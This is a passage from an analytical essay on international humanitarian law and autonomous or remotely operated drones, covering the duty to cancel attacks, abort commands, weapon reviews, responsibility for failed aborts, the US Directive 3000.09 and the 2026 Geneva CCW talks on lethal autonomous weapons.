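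The customary rule matters because several countries that make or use these weapons have not joined the treaty. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed it but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. The Protocol also applies mainly to wars between states, whereas Henckaerts marks Rule 19 as applying to civil wars and other non-international conflicts too. A lawyer assessing the strikes in Kabul or Minab would therefore rely on customary law.

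Within an armed force, the duties to verify the target and choose the weapon carefully fall on people who plan or decide on attacks. Article 57(2)(b) has no such limit, and Quéguiner reads it as also binding those who carry out attacks, because they may learn something the planners did not know. He describes a tank driver who is about to fire at a bridge and sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver must at least suspend the attack to let them leave, or ask for confirmation of the order.

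But an operator may not know enough to judge whether the harm is excessive. A person attacking one bridge may think destroying it is pointless, although destroying every bridge on the river would stop an army. Some authors conclude that in such operations only those who give the orders are criminally responsible. Quéguiner thinks this goes too far, because the duty to cancel exists for cases in which the planners were wrong or the facts have changed.

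In a round-table talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), the speaker argued that the duty falls on people with both the authority and the practical ability to take precautions. The speaker also rejected the view, found in some states' declarations, that certain precautions concern only commanders above a particular rank. Under this test, a drone operator who has an abort button but no permission to press it has the ability without the authority, so responsibility shifts towards whoever withheld permission.

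### Whether the duty requires an abort command

Artillery shells cannot be recalled, and ballistic missiles generally cannot either. Armies had used both for decades when states negotiated the Protocol, and the Protocol did not ban them. If the duty to cancel required every weapon to have an abort command, nearly all artillery would be unlawful, and states do not treat it that way. Quéguiner's account of feasibility supports the same conclusion, since he says armed forces need not do what is objectively impossible.

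The duty also arises only when a problem "becomes apparent". A basic Shahed has no camera, so its crew may never learn that a bus has parked beside the target. Taken alone, this condition would let an attacker avoid the duty by choosing a weapon that sends back no information.

Circumstances have far more time to change after a drone is launched than after a shell is fired. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, observe that users of autonomous weapons can decide to use force further in advance than with traditional weapons, based on assumptions about the situation at the time of the attack. They leave open how far ahead people may make the legal assessments. The ICRC adds that relevant changes are likely to be more probable and larger when an operation lasts longer or covers a wider area. It also holds that instructions given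 before an attack are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel continues after they are given.

Both arguments are sound within their limits, and the conflict between them depends largely on when feasibility is judged. The crew of a drone without a receiver can do nothing to cancel the attack after launch, but the attacker may have been able to choose a drone with a receiver. The ICRC judges feasibility from the choice of weapon. It says that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon.

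The ICRC's paper does not cover weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a chosen target, so it does not directly address a basic Shahed or a Ukrainian FPV drone. But Article 57 applies to the choice of any weapon, and the same reasoning seems right for these drones. The duty to cancel does not make every weapon without an abort command unlawful, but an attacker using one has to rule out more problems before launch.

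### How to make up for a missing abort command

The ICRC says autonomous weapons need to let users monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. If a weapon doesn't allow this, it must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC also wants limits on the targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and would allow these weapons only where there are no civilians.

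Some of this is the ICRC's reading of existing law, and some is a proposal for a new treaty, which the ICRC urged states to start negotiating in August 2026. The two are hard to separate because, as the ICRC acknowledges, states disagree about which limits existing law already imposes.

Treaties on older weapons that work without an operator provide precedents for these limits. The ICRC cites a 1907 convention under which certain naval mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires measures such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts a weapon that scatters small explosives only if it meets several conditions, including that it contains fewer than ten of them and that each can destroy and deactivate itself. In each case, states had to agree on specific restrictions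 on how the weapon worked or where armies could use it, which suggests that the general duty to take precautions had not settled the details.

Limits on targets are especially useful when nobody can intervene. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their status is less likely to change before the weapon arrives. It contrasts them with utility trucks used by soldiers, which may look the same as trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Even with this limit, an attacker also has to consider who may be near the target.

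The timing and direction of an attack can also reduce the risk to civilians. Quéguiner recalls that Allied bombers in the Second World War attacked factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack bridges lengthwise so that bombs that missed would fall in the river rather than on houses. The crew of a drone without a link can use the same methods. If a factory closes at 6 p.m., the crew can launch a four-hour flight at 4 p.m. so that the drone arrives at 8 p.m.

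The rules are harder to apply to a weapon that searches for its target. According to the ICRC, people must assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon, for the whole area and period of its operation. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that they cannot finish verification at that point. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the particular object that the weapon will attack. The last task cannot be done until the weapon has found an object.

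Before launching a Harpy, its crew can check that the stored signals belong to military radars and that the area is suitable, but they cannot check the particular radar it will find three hours later or what is parked beside it. The ICRC proposes restricting the search so tightly that every possible strike would be lawful. Sari examines how people and machines divide verification, which leaves the harder question of whether a machine may do the part after launch. This dispute hardly arises with a Shahed sent to fixed coordinates, because the crew selects a specific target and must verify it before launch.

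Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of IHL that differ on whether software that detects bystanders and breaks off the attack could fulfil the duty to cancel. If the law governs only the effects of an attack, an army may use any mixture of people and machines that produces lawful results. If it also requires people to make certain judgements, reliable software would not be enough. The ICRC takes the second view and says that a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Even on the first view, an attacker would need good evidence that the software recognises the reasons to stop.

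### Thirty seconds, four hours, and four hours with a link

Suppose an army wants to destroy military lorries parked on the edge of a town. It could fire a shell that takes 30 seconds to arrive, send a drone that flies for four hours without a link, or send the same drone with a camera and a working link. Just before launch, a scout confirms there are no civilians nearby.

Suppose also that something happens once every eight hours, on average, that would make the attack unlawful, such as a full bus parking among the lorries and staying there. If these events are random, the chance of at least one before impact is:

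chance of a change = 1 − e^(−flight time ÷ average time between changes)

For the drone with a link, we assume that the operator looks carefully shortly before the dive and recognises four out of five such changes in time to abort.

| Weapon | Chance of a change before impact | Chance that the attack still goes ahead unlawfully |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, 30 seconds | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Drone without a link, 4 hours | 39% | 39% |
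| Drone with a link, 4 hours | 39% | 8% |

These inputs are invented, and a real operator might do much better or worse. The link makes a large difference to the drone, but the shell still does better because little can change in the short time before it lands. The shell would lose this advantage if the gun crew relied on a report that was already four hours old. The comparison depends on how old the information is when the weapon hits, including any delay before launch.

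Article 57(2)(b) could require someone to stop the attack in flight only in the third case. An attacker using the shell or the drone without a link has to account for foreseeable changes before firing. An army that expects buses to use the parking area cannot ignore them because none was there at launch. With a 39% chance that a full bus will arrive, it may have to choose another weapon or not attack at all.

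By the same formula, the chance of an unlawful attack by the drone without a link falls to 6% if the army launches it from much closer, so that it flies for only 30 minutes. The chance falls to 0.6% if the flight still lasts four hours but the target is an isolated radar where such changes happen only once every 30 days. Both are lower than the 8% for the drone with a link. Tighter limits can therefore protect civilians as well as an abort command does, but the army has to give up some targets or bring its launch crew closer to the enemy.

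### When an attacker has both drones

Article 57 does not oblige a state to buy drones with links. On the similar problem of precision weapons, Quéguiner concludes that a state need not acquire the most precise weapons on the market, even if it can afford them, but must use those it has when practically possible.

When Quéguiner wrote, most legal scholars did not accept that armies had a duty to use even the precision weapons they already had in stock. Danielle Infeld had argued that the law of war does not require an attacker to use the most discriminating weapon against a particular target. Yoram Dinstein objected that such a duty would discriminate between rich and poor armies. Quéguiner answers that the law exists to protect civilians, and that the word "feasible" already allows for differences in what armies have.

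The ICRC says that the precautions rule may in some circumstances require an attacker to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. For the lorries at the edge of town, the attacker should choose the drone with the link if the link is likely to work near the target, an operator is free to watch, and using this drone carries no serious military disadvantage. Under those conditions, leaving it unused would not seem to count as taking all feasible precautions.

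A commander could still have good reasons to use the drone without a link. Jamming might cut a link an hour before arrival, so the operator would never see the lorries. The army might have only a few drones with links and need them for targets next to homes. If the target were a radar on an uninhabited island, having a link might not save anyone. The link's cost is a weaker reason when the drone already costs far more than the radio, but an army at war may be short of parts as well as money.

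States may avoid the duty by never fitting links. Quéguiner rejects a similar objection to his view on precision weapons, because armies want precision mainly for military reasons. His reasoning is only partly reassuring for links, since Russia added them to some Shaheds but left them out of later V2Us. A state that removes a working link from a drone it plans to use near civilians should have to explain why keeping it was not feasible.

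### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says reviewers need to consider the weapon's normal or expected use and understand it well enough to predict what it will do. This need for predictability corresponds to the first of Boulanin and colleagues' three conditions for using autonomous weapons lawfully. People must be able to reliably foresee the weapons' effects, keep those effects within legal limits, and trace them back to the people responsible.

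A missing abort command would probably not make a drone fail its review. The law bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and a drone that reliably reaches its coordinates can be directed at a warship or an ammunition depot. A reviewer could approve the drone with conditions, such as a maximum flight time and a ban on using it against vehicles in towns. Those conditions would have to reach the people who plan attacks, which the analyst's note about Minab did not do.

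The review is also a good time to ask for details that manufacturers leave out of their brochures, such as the minimum height for an abort and what the weapon does when the link fails. Reviewers should ask for results from tests in realistic conditions.

According to the ICRC, a change that affects how a weapon works or what it does requires a new review. Adding a mesh modem to a Shahed would change what its operator could do, as would removing the modem from a V2U or training its software to attack another kind of object. Reviews could become demanding if engineers update the software every few weeks during a war, but changes that affect target selection or the ability to stop an attack need review most.

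Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that lawyers should be involved at the design stage, because otherwise engineers in effect decide important legal questions through technical choices about data, software and displays. An engineer who programs a drone to continue its attack after losing the link may see this as a way to improve the hit rate, while a lawyer might ask how often the target will be on a public road.

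Weapon reviews have limits even when states do them well. Each state reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret. Reviewers consider expected uses in general and cannot check every later attack. The commander still has to decide, for example, whether a bus is likely to be beside the targeted lorries at the time of the attack.

### Who is responsible when nobody stops the attack

An operator who had no way to intervene did not break the duty to cancel, but may still be responsible for an earlier decision. If the operator launched a drone at what they knew was a crowded market, the lack of an abort button is no defence. If the commander chose the target and gave the operator false information, the operator may have done nothing wrong.

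Automation does not remove the responsibility of an operator who could have intervened. A Reaper's sensor operator who keeps the laser on a crowd is actively guiding the missile, while a Harop operator who sees the same crowd and does not abort is letting a machine continue. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to act against breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so, so the Harop operator can also be responsible, provided that the danger was apparent and there was still time to abort.

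The Protocol's most serious offences concern wilful acts, such as making civilians the object of an attack or launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An operator who recognised a child too late to abort would not have committed such an offence, but one who recognised the child and deliberately let the attack continue might have.

Commanders can be responsible for their subordinates' breaches as well as for their own decisions. Article 86 applies to superiors who knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a breach was happening or about to happen, and who did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. This form of responsibility fits poorly when the operator was powerless, because the operator may not have committed a breach and a drone is not a subordinate. In such cases, examining the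 commander's own choices is more useful, such as the decision to use a drone with no operator link over a busy road or to have one operator supervise ten dives.

A programmer may have more influence over a drone's behaviour than the soldier who launches it but be harder to hold responsible. According to Just Security, developers choose the training data and design the operator's display, and mistakes in either can lead to attacks on the wrong targets. But a programmer may finish the work years before an attack and know nothing about its target. A prosecutor would normally have to show much more than a software error. Training a drone to recognise propane tanks for strikes on petrol stations, as Ukrainian officials say happened before the Zaporizhzhia attack, would be stronger evidence against the programmer than a fault in software meant for warships.

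Quéguiner describes a similar chain in intelligence work. Intelligence services are responsible if they supply unreliable information, while planners are responsible if incompetence, negligence or bad faith leads them to make the wrong decision with reliable information. He also notes that the planners who suspended the attacks on the Yugoslav convoy acted properly in doing so, but could still be responsible for not having had doubts before the first attack.

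A state can be responsible even if no court could convict an individual. Article 91 makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. According to Quéguiner, negligence can make a state responsible, but a mistake made despite all feasible precautions does not. If a well-maintained drone suffers an unforeseeable fault and hits a house, there may be no violation. But if the manufacturer had reported the fault a month earlier and the air force had kept launching the same model, the state would have a much weaker defence.

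A single failure is harder to assess when the overall record is good. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that a small number of failures did not necessarily mean that the precautions were inadequate. Quéguiner agrees but says that investigators must still examine each incident, and that repeated failures call for better precautions. If American checks had worked for 99% of the roughly 1,000 targets hit on the first day of the war with Iran, they would still have failed for about ten, and the success rate alone would not explain why a school was among the targets.

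### The supervisor who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, has warned that the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator may shield the technology and the organisation behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. Her main examples are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447, but the idea fits drone operators well. An army could put one person in front of ten video feeds, call that person the supervisor, and blame him or her for not pressing the abort button when something goes wrong.

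IHL offers some protection to a supervisor blamed for failing to abort an attack. The test in the IIHL talk requires the practical ability to cancel as well as the authority, and serious criminal charges generally require more than carelessness. A supervisor who had two seconds to react should not be convicted for failing to abort. These protections are less useful outside a courtroom, where a superior can end a career without proving intent. They also depend on evidence that the armed force usually controls, such as the record of what was on the screen and when the link failed.

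Another reply is to stop treating the operator as the main safeguard. Just Security divides human control among developers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators may in some ways have the least. It warns that intervention can become more symbolic than real when a display hides uncertainty or offers only a limited override. This is a fairer description of who shapes an attack, but it also makes it easier for each person to blame someone else. When the official inquiry into the Kabul strike found no violation of law, nobody became a scapegoat, but the families might reasonably ask whether anyone was responsible.

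Giving operators few enough weapons to watch and the authority to abort without asking permission is a better answer to Elish's problem than removing the operators. Without operators in the role, they could no longer take the blame, but people near the target would lose whatever chance the operators had to protect them. The armed force should also record what each operator could see and which commands the weapon would still accept. An investigator could then compare when the bus became visible with the last abort point, and determine whether the operator ever had a chance to stop the attack.

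## Rules on intervention: the US directive and the Geneva talks

Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel some attacks, but no treaty specifically requires states to build autonomous weapons so that a human can stop them. The closest substitutes are a directive that binds only the US Department of Defense and a non-binding text that 128 states agreed on in Geneva in September 2026. Both call for human judgment without guaranteeing that anyone can call off a particular strike.

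### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It covers weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically (annotated copy in Scharre, 2023).

With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets, which can include "specific target groups", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a human watches. The directive requires that this human be able to intervene and end an engagement before it causes an unacceptable level of damage, which for a drone with a single warhead means before impact.

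The directive doesn't require supervision, however. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, "includes, but is not limited to" supervised ones, so a weapon that nobody can override also fits it. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on American policy, interprets the directive more strictly, as requiring that commanders and operators be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the directive's treatment of fire-and-forget missiles, which count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call them back.

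The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, a drone given 30 minutes to find and attack a radar in a certain valley must stop or ask the operator once the time is up. If a bus parks beside the radar after ten minutes, the rule doesn't require the drone to stop or ask, because it is still within its time and area limits.

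Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft lost communications, it was not to select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. The result is much the same under the 2023 definitions, since a drone that began choosing targets after losing its link would be autonomous. But neither version requires a drone to abandon a target that the operator has already marked, so a drone with target lock is allowed to hit the marked truck after losing its signal.

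The US directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but not semi-autonomous ones. A drone that finishes an attack without a link therefore needs fewer approvals than one that picks between two trucks, even if an operator could still call off the second drone.

### How much judgment is "appropriate"

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has deliberately set no fixed threshold for "appropriate", on the view that the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. According to the Lieber Institute, for example, a system that shoots down drones in a dangerous area may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

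This flexibility is sensible, because a rule strict enough for a loitering munition over a city could leave a ship undefended. But the requirement for "judgment" doesn't specify when somebody has to exercise it. A commander could study a target for a week, judge it correctly and then launch a drone that nobody can recall. The article describes a naval operator in the Red Sea who must use judgment before authorising a loitering munition to attack a suspect vessel. It doesn't discuss what happens if the operator changes their mind after authorising the attack.

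Judgment can also become a formality before launch. The same article cites accounts that Israeli operators in the Gaza war spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. It acknowledges that American doctrine is very different, but argues that a flexible standard can weaken quickly when a machine produces targets faster than people can check them.

In May 2026, the article still described the 2023 version of the directive as the foundation of American policy. It also described a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted extra contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon resisted them and insisted on access for "any lawful use". The directive is only a policy, so the department that wrote it can change it.

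### Why "and/or" does not guarantee an abort

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch held 30 days of formal meetings on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

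The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, listed measures for human judgment and control. One was that states should ensure that LAWS can be deactivated in time "and/or" have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

The "and/or" lets a state choose either half. A munition that searches for radars for six hours, has no receiver for commands, and destroys itself if it finds nothing would satisfy the measure. If it found a radar after two hours and an ambulance was parked alongside, it would attack before the self-destruct timer ran out.

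Even the half of the measure about deactivation would not guarantee an abort, because the draft did not define "timely". An air-defence crew that switches off its battery after a mistaken launch may have acted in time to prevent the next launch, but the interceptor already in the air keeps going. The draft also said only that states "should" take the measure, and it stated that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did.

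Self-destruct mechanisms are still useful because they work without a link. A plain "and" would have required both and excluded munitions like the basic Harpy, which may be why "and/or" was easier to agree on.

In December, the alternative was also less permissive than it looks in isolation. The draft listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself, and it would have restricted LAWS to military objects. Such limits can partly make up for a missing abort command. But the restriction to military objects was gone by July 2026, and the chair's suggestions at the start of September dropped the limit on the number of attacks.

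In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC repeated its call to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

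### "Throughout the operation of the system"

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The main dispute over intervention began with a sentence proposed by the chair, under which human beings could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the expected effects of an attack that it would comply with the law.

Pakistan's delegate saw a loophole in the word "provided". A state could satisfy the sentence by determining in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act, since a careful commander may have no way to stop a drone.

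Ireland proposed a stronger version, in which people would not need constant direct control but must remain able to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". The wording comes from a speech-recognition transcript published by the United Nations (2026), which is not an official record, but two delegations read out the same phrase.

Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human probably can't intervene meaningfully. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 3 kilometres away arrives in 10 seconds, less than the 12 seconds that the hypothetical drone operator in the first section needed to call off an attack.

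Air defence is the most favourable case for Singapore's argument. Even there, a crew that can't stop one interceptor may still be able to switch off the battery before it fires another. A drone that searches for vehicles for four hours gives people plenty of time to change their minds. A rule could treat interceptors and such drones differently without dropping the requirement for intervention altogether.

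Norway answered Singapore by reading the Irish phrase more narrowly. When the law requires somebody to make a judgment, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. Norway also wanted to mention reassessment when circumstances change, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 continues after activation. On this reading, the capacity to intervene matters whenever new facts could change the legal answer, which is often the case on a long flight but seldom in a ten-second engagement.

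Finland made the most practical objection. Its delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, so a requirement that lasts "throughout" the operation is impossible to meet. Finland suggested deleting the phrase, and added that onboard software could still abort an attack after that point. Finland is right about the point of no return, but deleting the phrase removes the time element completely. A drafter could instead require the capacity to intervene until the last abort point, and ask states to test and record where that point is.

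Israel had serious concerns about the Irish proposal too. It had already objected to the term "human judgment and control", because some readers might take it to mean continuing control while the weapon operates. It preferred "control and human judgment", and said that people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. By that standard, a crew that programs a Harpy's search area and does nothing more after launch could have exercised all the judgment required.

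Sri Lanka took the opposite view and called the word "indirect" a critical loophole, because it could reduce human control to programming before the mission. The country wanted real-time control but acknowledged the practical difficulties and was open to a compromise.

The ICRC's position was more permissive than Sri Lanka's. Its delegate told the meeting that the law of war does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. The law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A four-hour search near a town would probably fail this test unless somebody could watch and intervene.

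### A list of duties or a list of examples

States also disagreed about the measures for putting control into practice. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary for autonomous weapons, even if the details varied. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or flight time, and that the deactivation measure required only that a user be able to deactivate the weapon. The ICRC argued that making this measure optional would make it meaningless.

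Israel wanted the list introduced with "can include, where appropriate". Canada and Australia also opposed making every measure compulsory in all circumstances. In Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, and to attach the word "human" to control as well as to judgment. If the text says "control and human judgment", a state could argue that a machine may exercise the control.

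In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In September it named three measures it considered always necessary for attacks: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It wanted deactivation to be required only "to the extent feasible", and only once a weapon no longer served its military purpose. A drone heading for a lorry with a bus beside it still serves its military purpose, so this measure alone would not require its deactivation.

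However, the American delegation also offered a measure closer to operator intervention than anything in the December list. States would take steps, again to the extent feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene. The delegation was responding to a concern from Ireland and others that a long time could pass between a human decision and its effects. The word "feasible" weakens the measure, because a state that has built a drone without a receiver can say that cancelling was never feasible, unless feasibility also covers the choice of drone.

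China said that human control should be at the core of the text, which sounds stricter than the American position, but it also supported the statement that control need not be constant and had concerns about limits on the scale, duration and area of operations. It suggested that developers build in suitable deactivation and self-destruct capabilities "as needed", and mentioned small weapons that deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. This would protect bystanders from a drone that its operator can no longer control, whereas makers of target-lock modules sell the ability to continue an attack after the connection is lost.

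Russia wanted to leave the specific forms and methods of control to each state. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate told a later meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, but he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. Under that approach, Russia could presumably decide for itself that programming a V2U before launch was enough control.

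### What the September text lost

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacturing and related matters (United Nations, 2026). Under the December version of that paragraph, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that could not be used lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

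More deletions followed before the group adopted its report. The chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, although the talks ran into the early hours of Saturday after he had proposed to stop the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what went missing:

- references to design and development;
- law other than international humanitarian law;
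- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Dropping design and development from the text probably matters most for intervention. Engineers have to build in an abort command before anyone can use it, so a rule that covers only use cannot help an operator whose drone was built without a receiver. The damage is limited because states that have joined Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons, and the adopted text keeps a measure on legal reviews. Dropping predictability is also a loss, because operators may have more to correct when a weapon is less predictable.

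The change on applicable law may be smaller than the list suggests. When the chair presented the result a week later, he said it required control and human judgment to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict". This phrase is somewhat broader than humanitarian law but narrower than the earlier references to international law in general.

Human Rights Watch and Russia reacted differently to the outcome of the Geneva talks, but accounts of who pushed for changes are fairly consistent. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, says Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

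The text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that can't comply. Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation measure among the deletions. By 1 September, the proposed version was simpler than December's and referred to LAWS that people can deactivate or neutralise in time. Neither Human Rights Watch's account nor the chair's presentation quotes the final wording, so they don't show whether states kept "timely" after the American objection. Neither lists Ireland's phrase among the things that states kept.

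According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, said just before the adoption that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards. It added that they should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A state that wanted to build a drone without an abort command could cite that statement, though it is only Turkey's interpretation and doesn't bind anyone else.

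### Does a drone with target lock count?

These measures apply only to weapons that meet the definition of LAWS. InfoCom, a Greek news site citing AFP, reports that the adopted definition covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. The December draft was similar, and specified that a weapon still counted if a human's only role was to set the parameters of its targets.

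In September, delegates debated an exception for weapons whose target a human has chosen. Under the version Singapore read out (United Nations, 2026, transcript for the morning of 1 September), a system would not count as LAWS when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Norway gave an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate as an example of a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road as an example of a specific group. It said three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be such a group, so a weapon sent after all three would count as LAWS.

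Before the adoption, the chair recorded a similar understanding. Under this understanding, people must have determined the group of targets themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the machine decides which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous.

An ordinary drone with target lock therefore falls outside the definition when its operator has marked one particular truck. Applied to other weapons, the chair's explanation appears to give these results:

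| Weapon | What people determined | LAWS? | Can an operator stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone locked on to a marked truck | The truck | No | While the link works |
| Harop diving on a marked target | The target | No | While the link works |
| Basic Shahed sent to a building | The building | No | No |
| Harpy searching for radars | An area and a class of target | Yes | No command advertised |
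| Zaporizhzhia drone, on Ukraine's account | A petrol station and a kind of object | Yes | No |

The definition of LAWS depends on whether a person chose the target, so it excludes the basic Shahed, even though its operator cannot stop it after launch. A Geneva rule on deactivating LAWS would therefore not apply to an attack with a Shahed, but Article 57 still does.

Some drones are harder to classify. The chair said that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A Hornet can reportedly run the whole process without a person, even if a unit's rules leave the choice to the operator. Its capability suggests that it counts, but the exception suggests that it doesn't when an operator has picked the truck. The exception probably has to apply attack by attack, because otherwise an unused software mode would matter more than what the operator did. The American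 directive avoids some of this difficulty because it classifies a weapon by what it is *meant* to engage, but that gives more weight to its makers' intentions.

Software that moves the operator's mark causes a different problem, because the machine may attack a target other than the one the human chose. An investigator would need the video and the drone's records to tell whether the attack met the definition.

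Delegates also argued about a proposal to make the exception depend on people determining the moment of engagement as well as the target. Israel objected that the essential question is who determines the target. Singapore said nobody can determine the exact circumstances of an attack in advance, only the expected ones. China warned that the addition would bring in many non-autonomous weapons, because forces have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War.

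The objections to the wording are fair, but the concern behind it is sound. If only the target matters, a drone sent after a vehicle with a known licence plate falls outside the definition even if it finds the vehicle three days later in front of a school. Timing makes little difference for a lock that lasts 45 seconds. In the recorded explanation of the final definition, the chair does not mention timing and leaves the definition open to future changes.

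### Two more years

The September report went to the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, formally proposed negotiations on binding rules.

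Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". States settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

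In the early hours of 21 November, states at the Geneva talks gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts must also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" and saying that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution a month earlier.

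The experts still have plenty of time under their mandate to return to intervention. They could replace "timely" with a last abort point that states must test, or extend the rules on deactivation to drones that attack targets chosen by people. But the talks require consensus, so any of the three opponents can still block these changes. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did over cluster munitions, but a treaty without those three would not bind the countries that make the Harpy, the Switchblade and the V2U.
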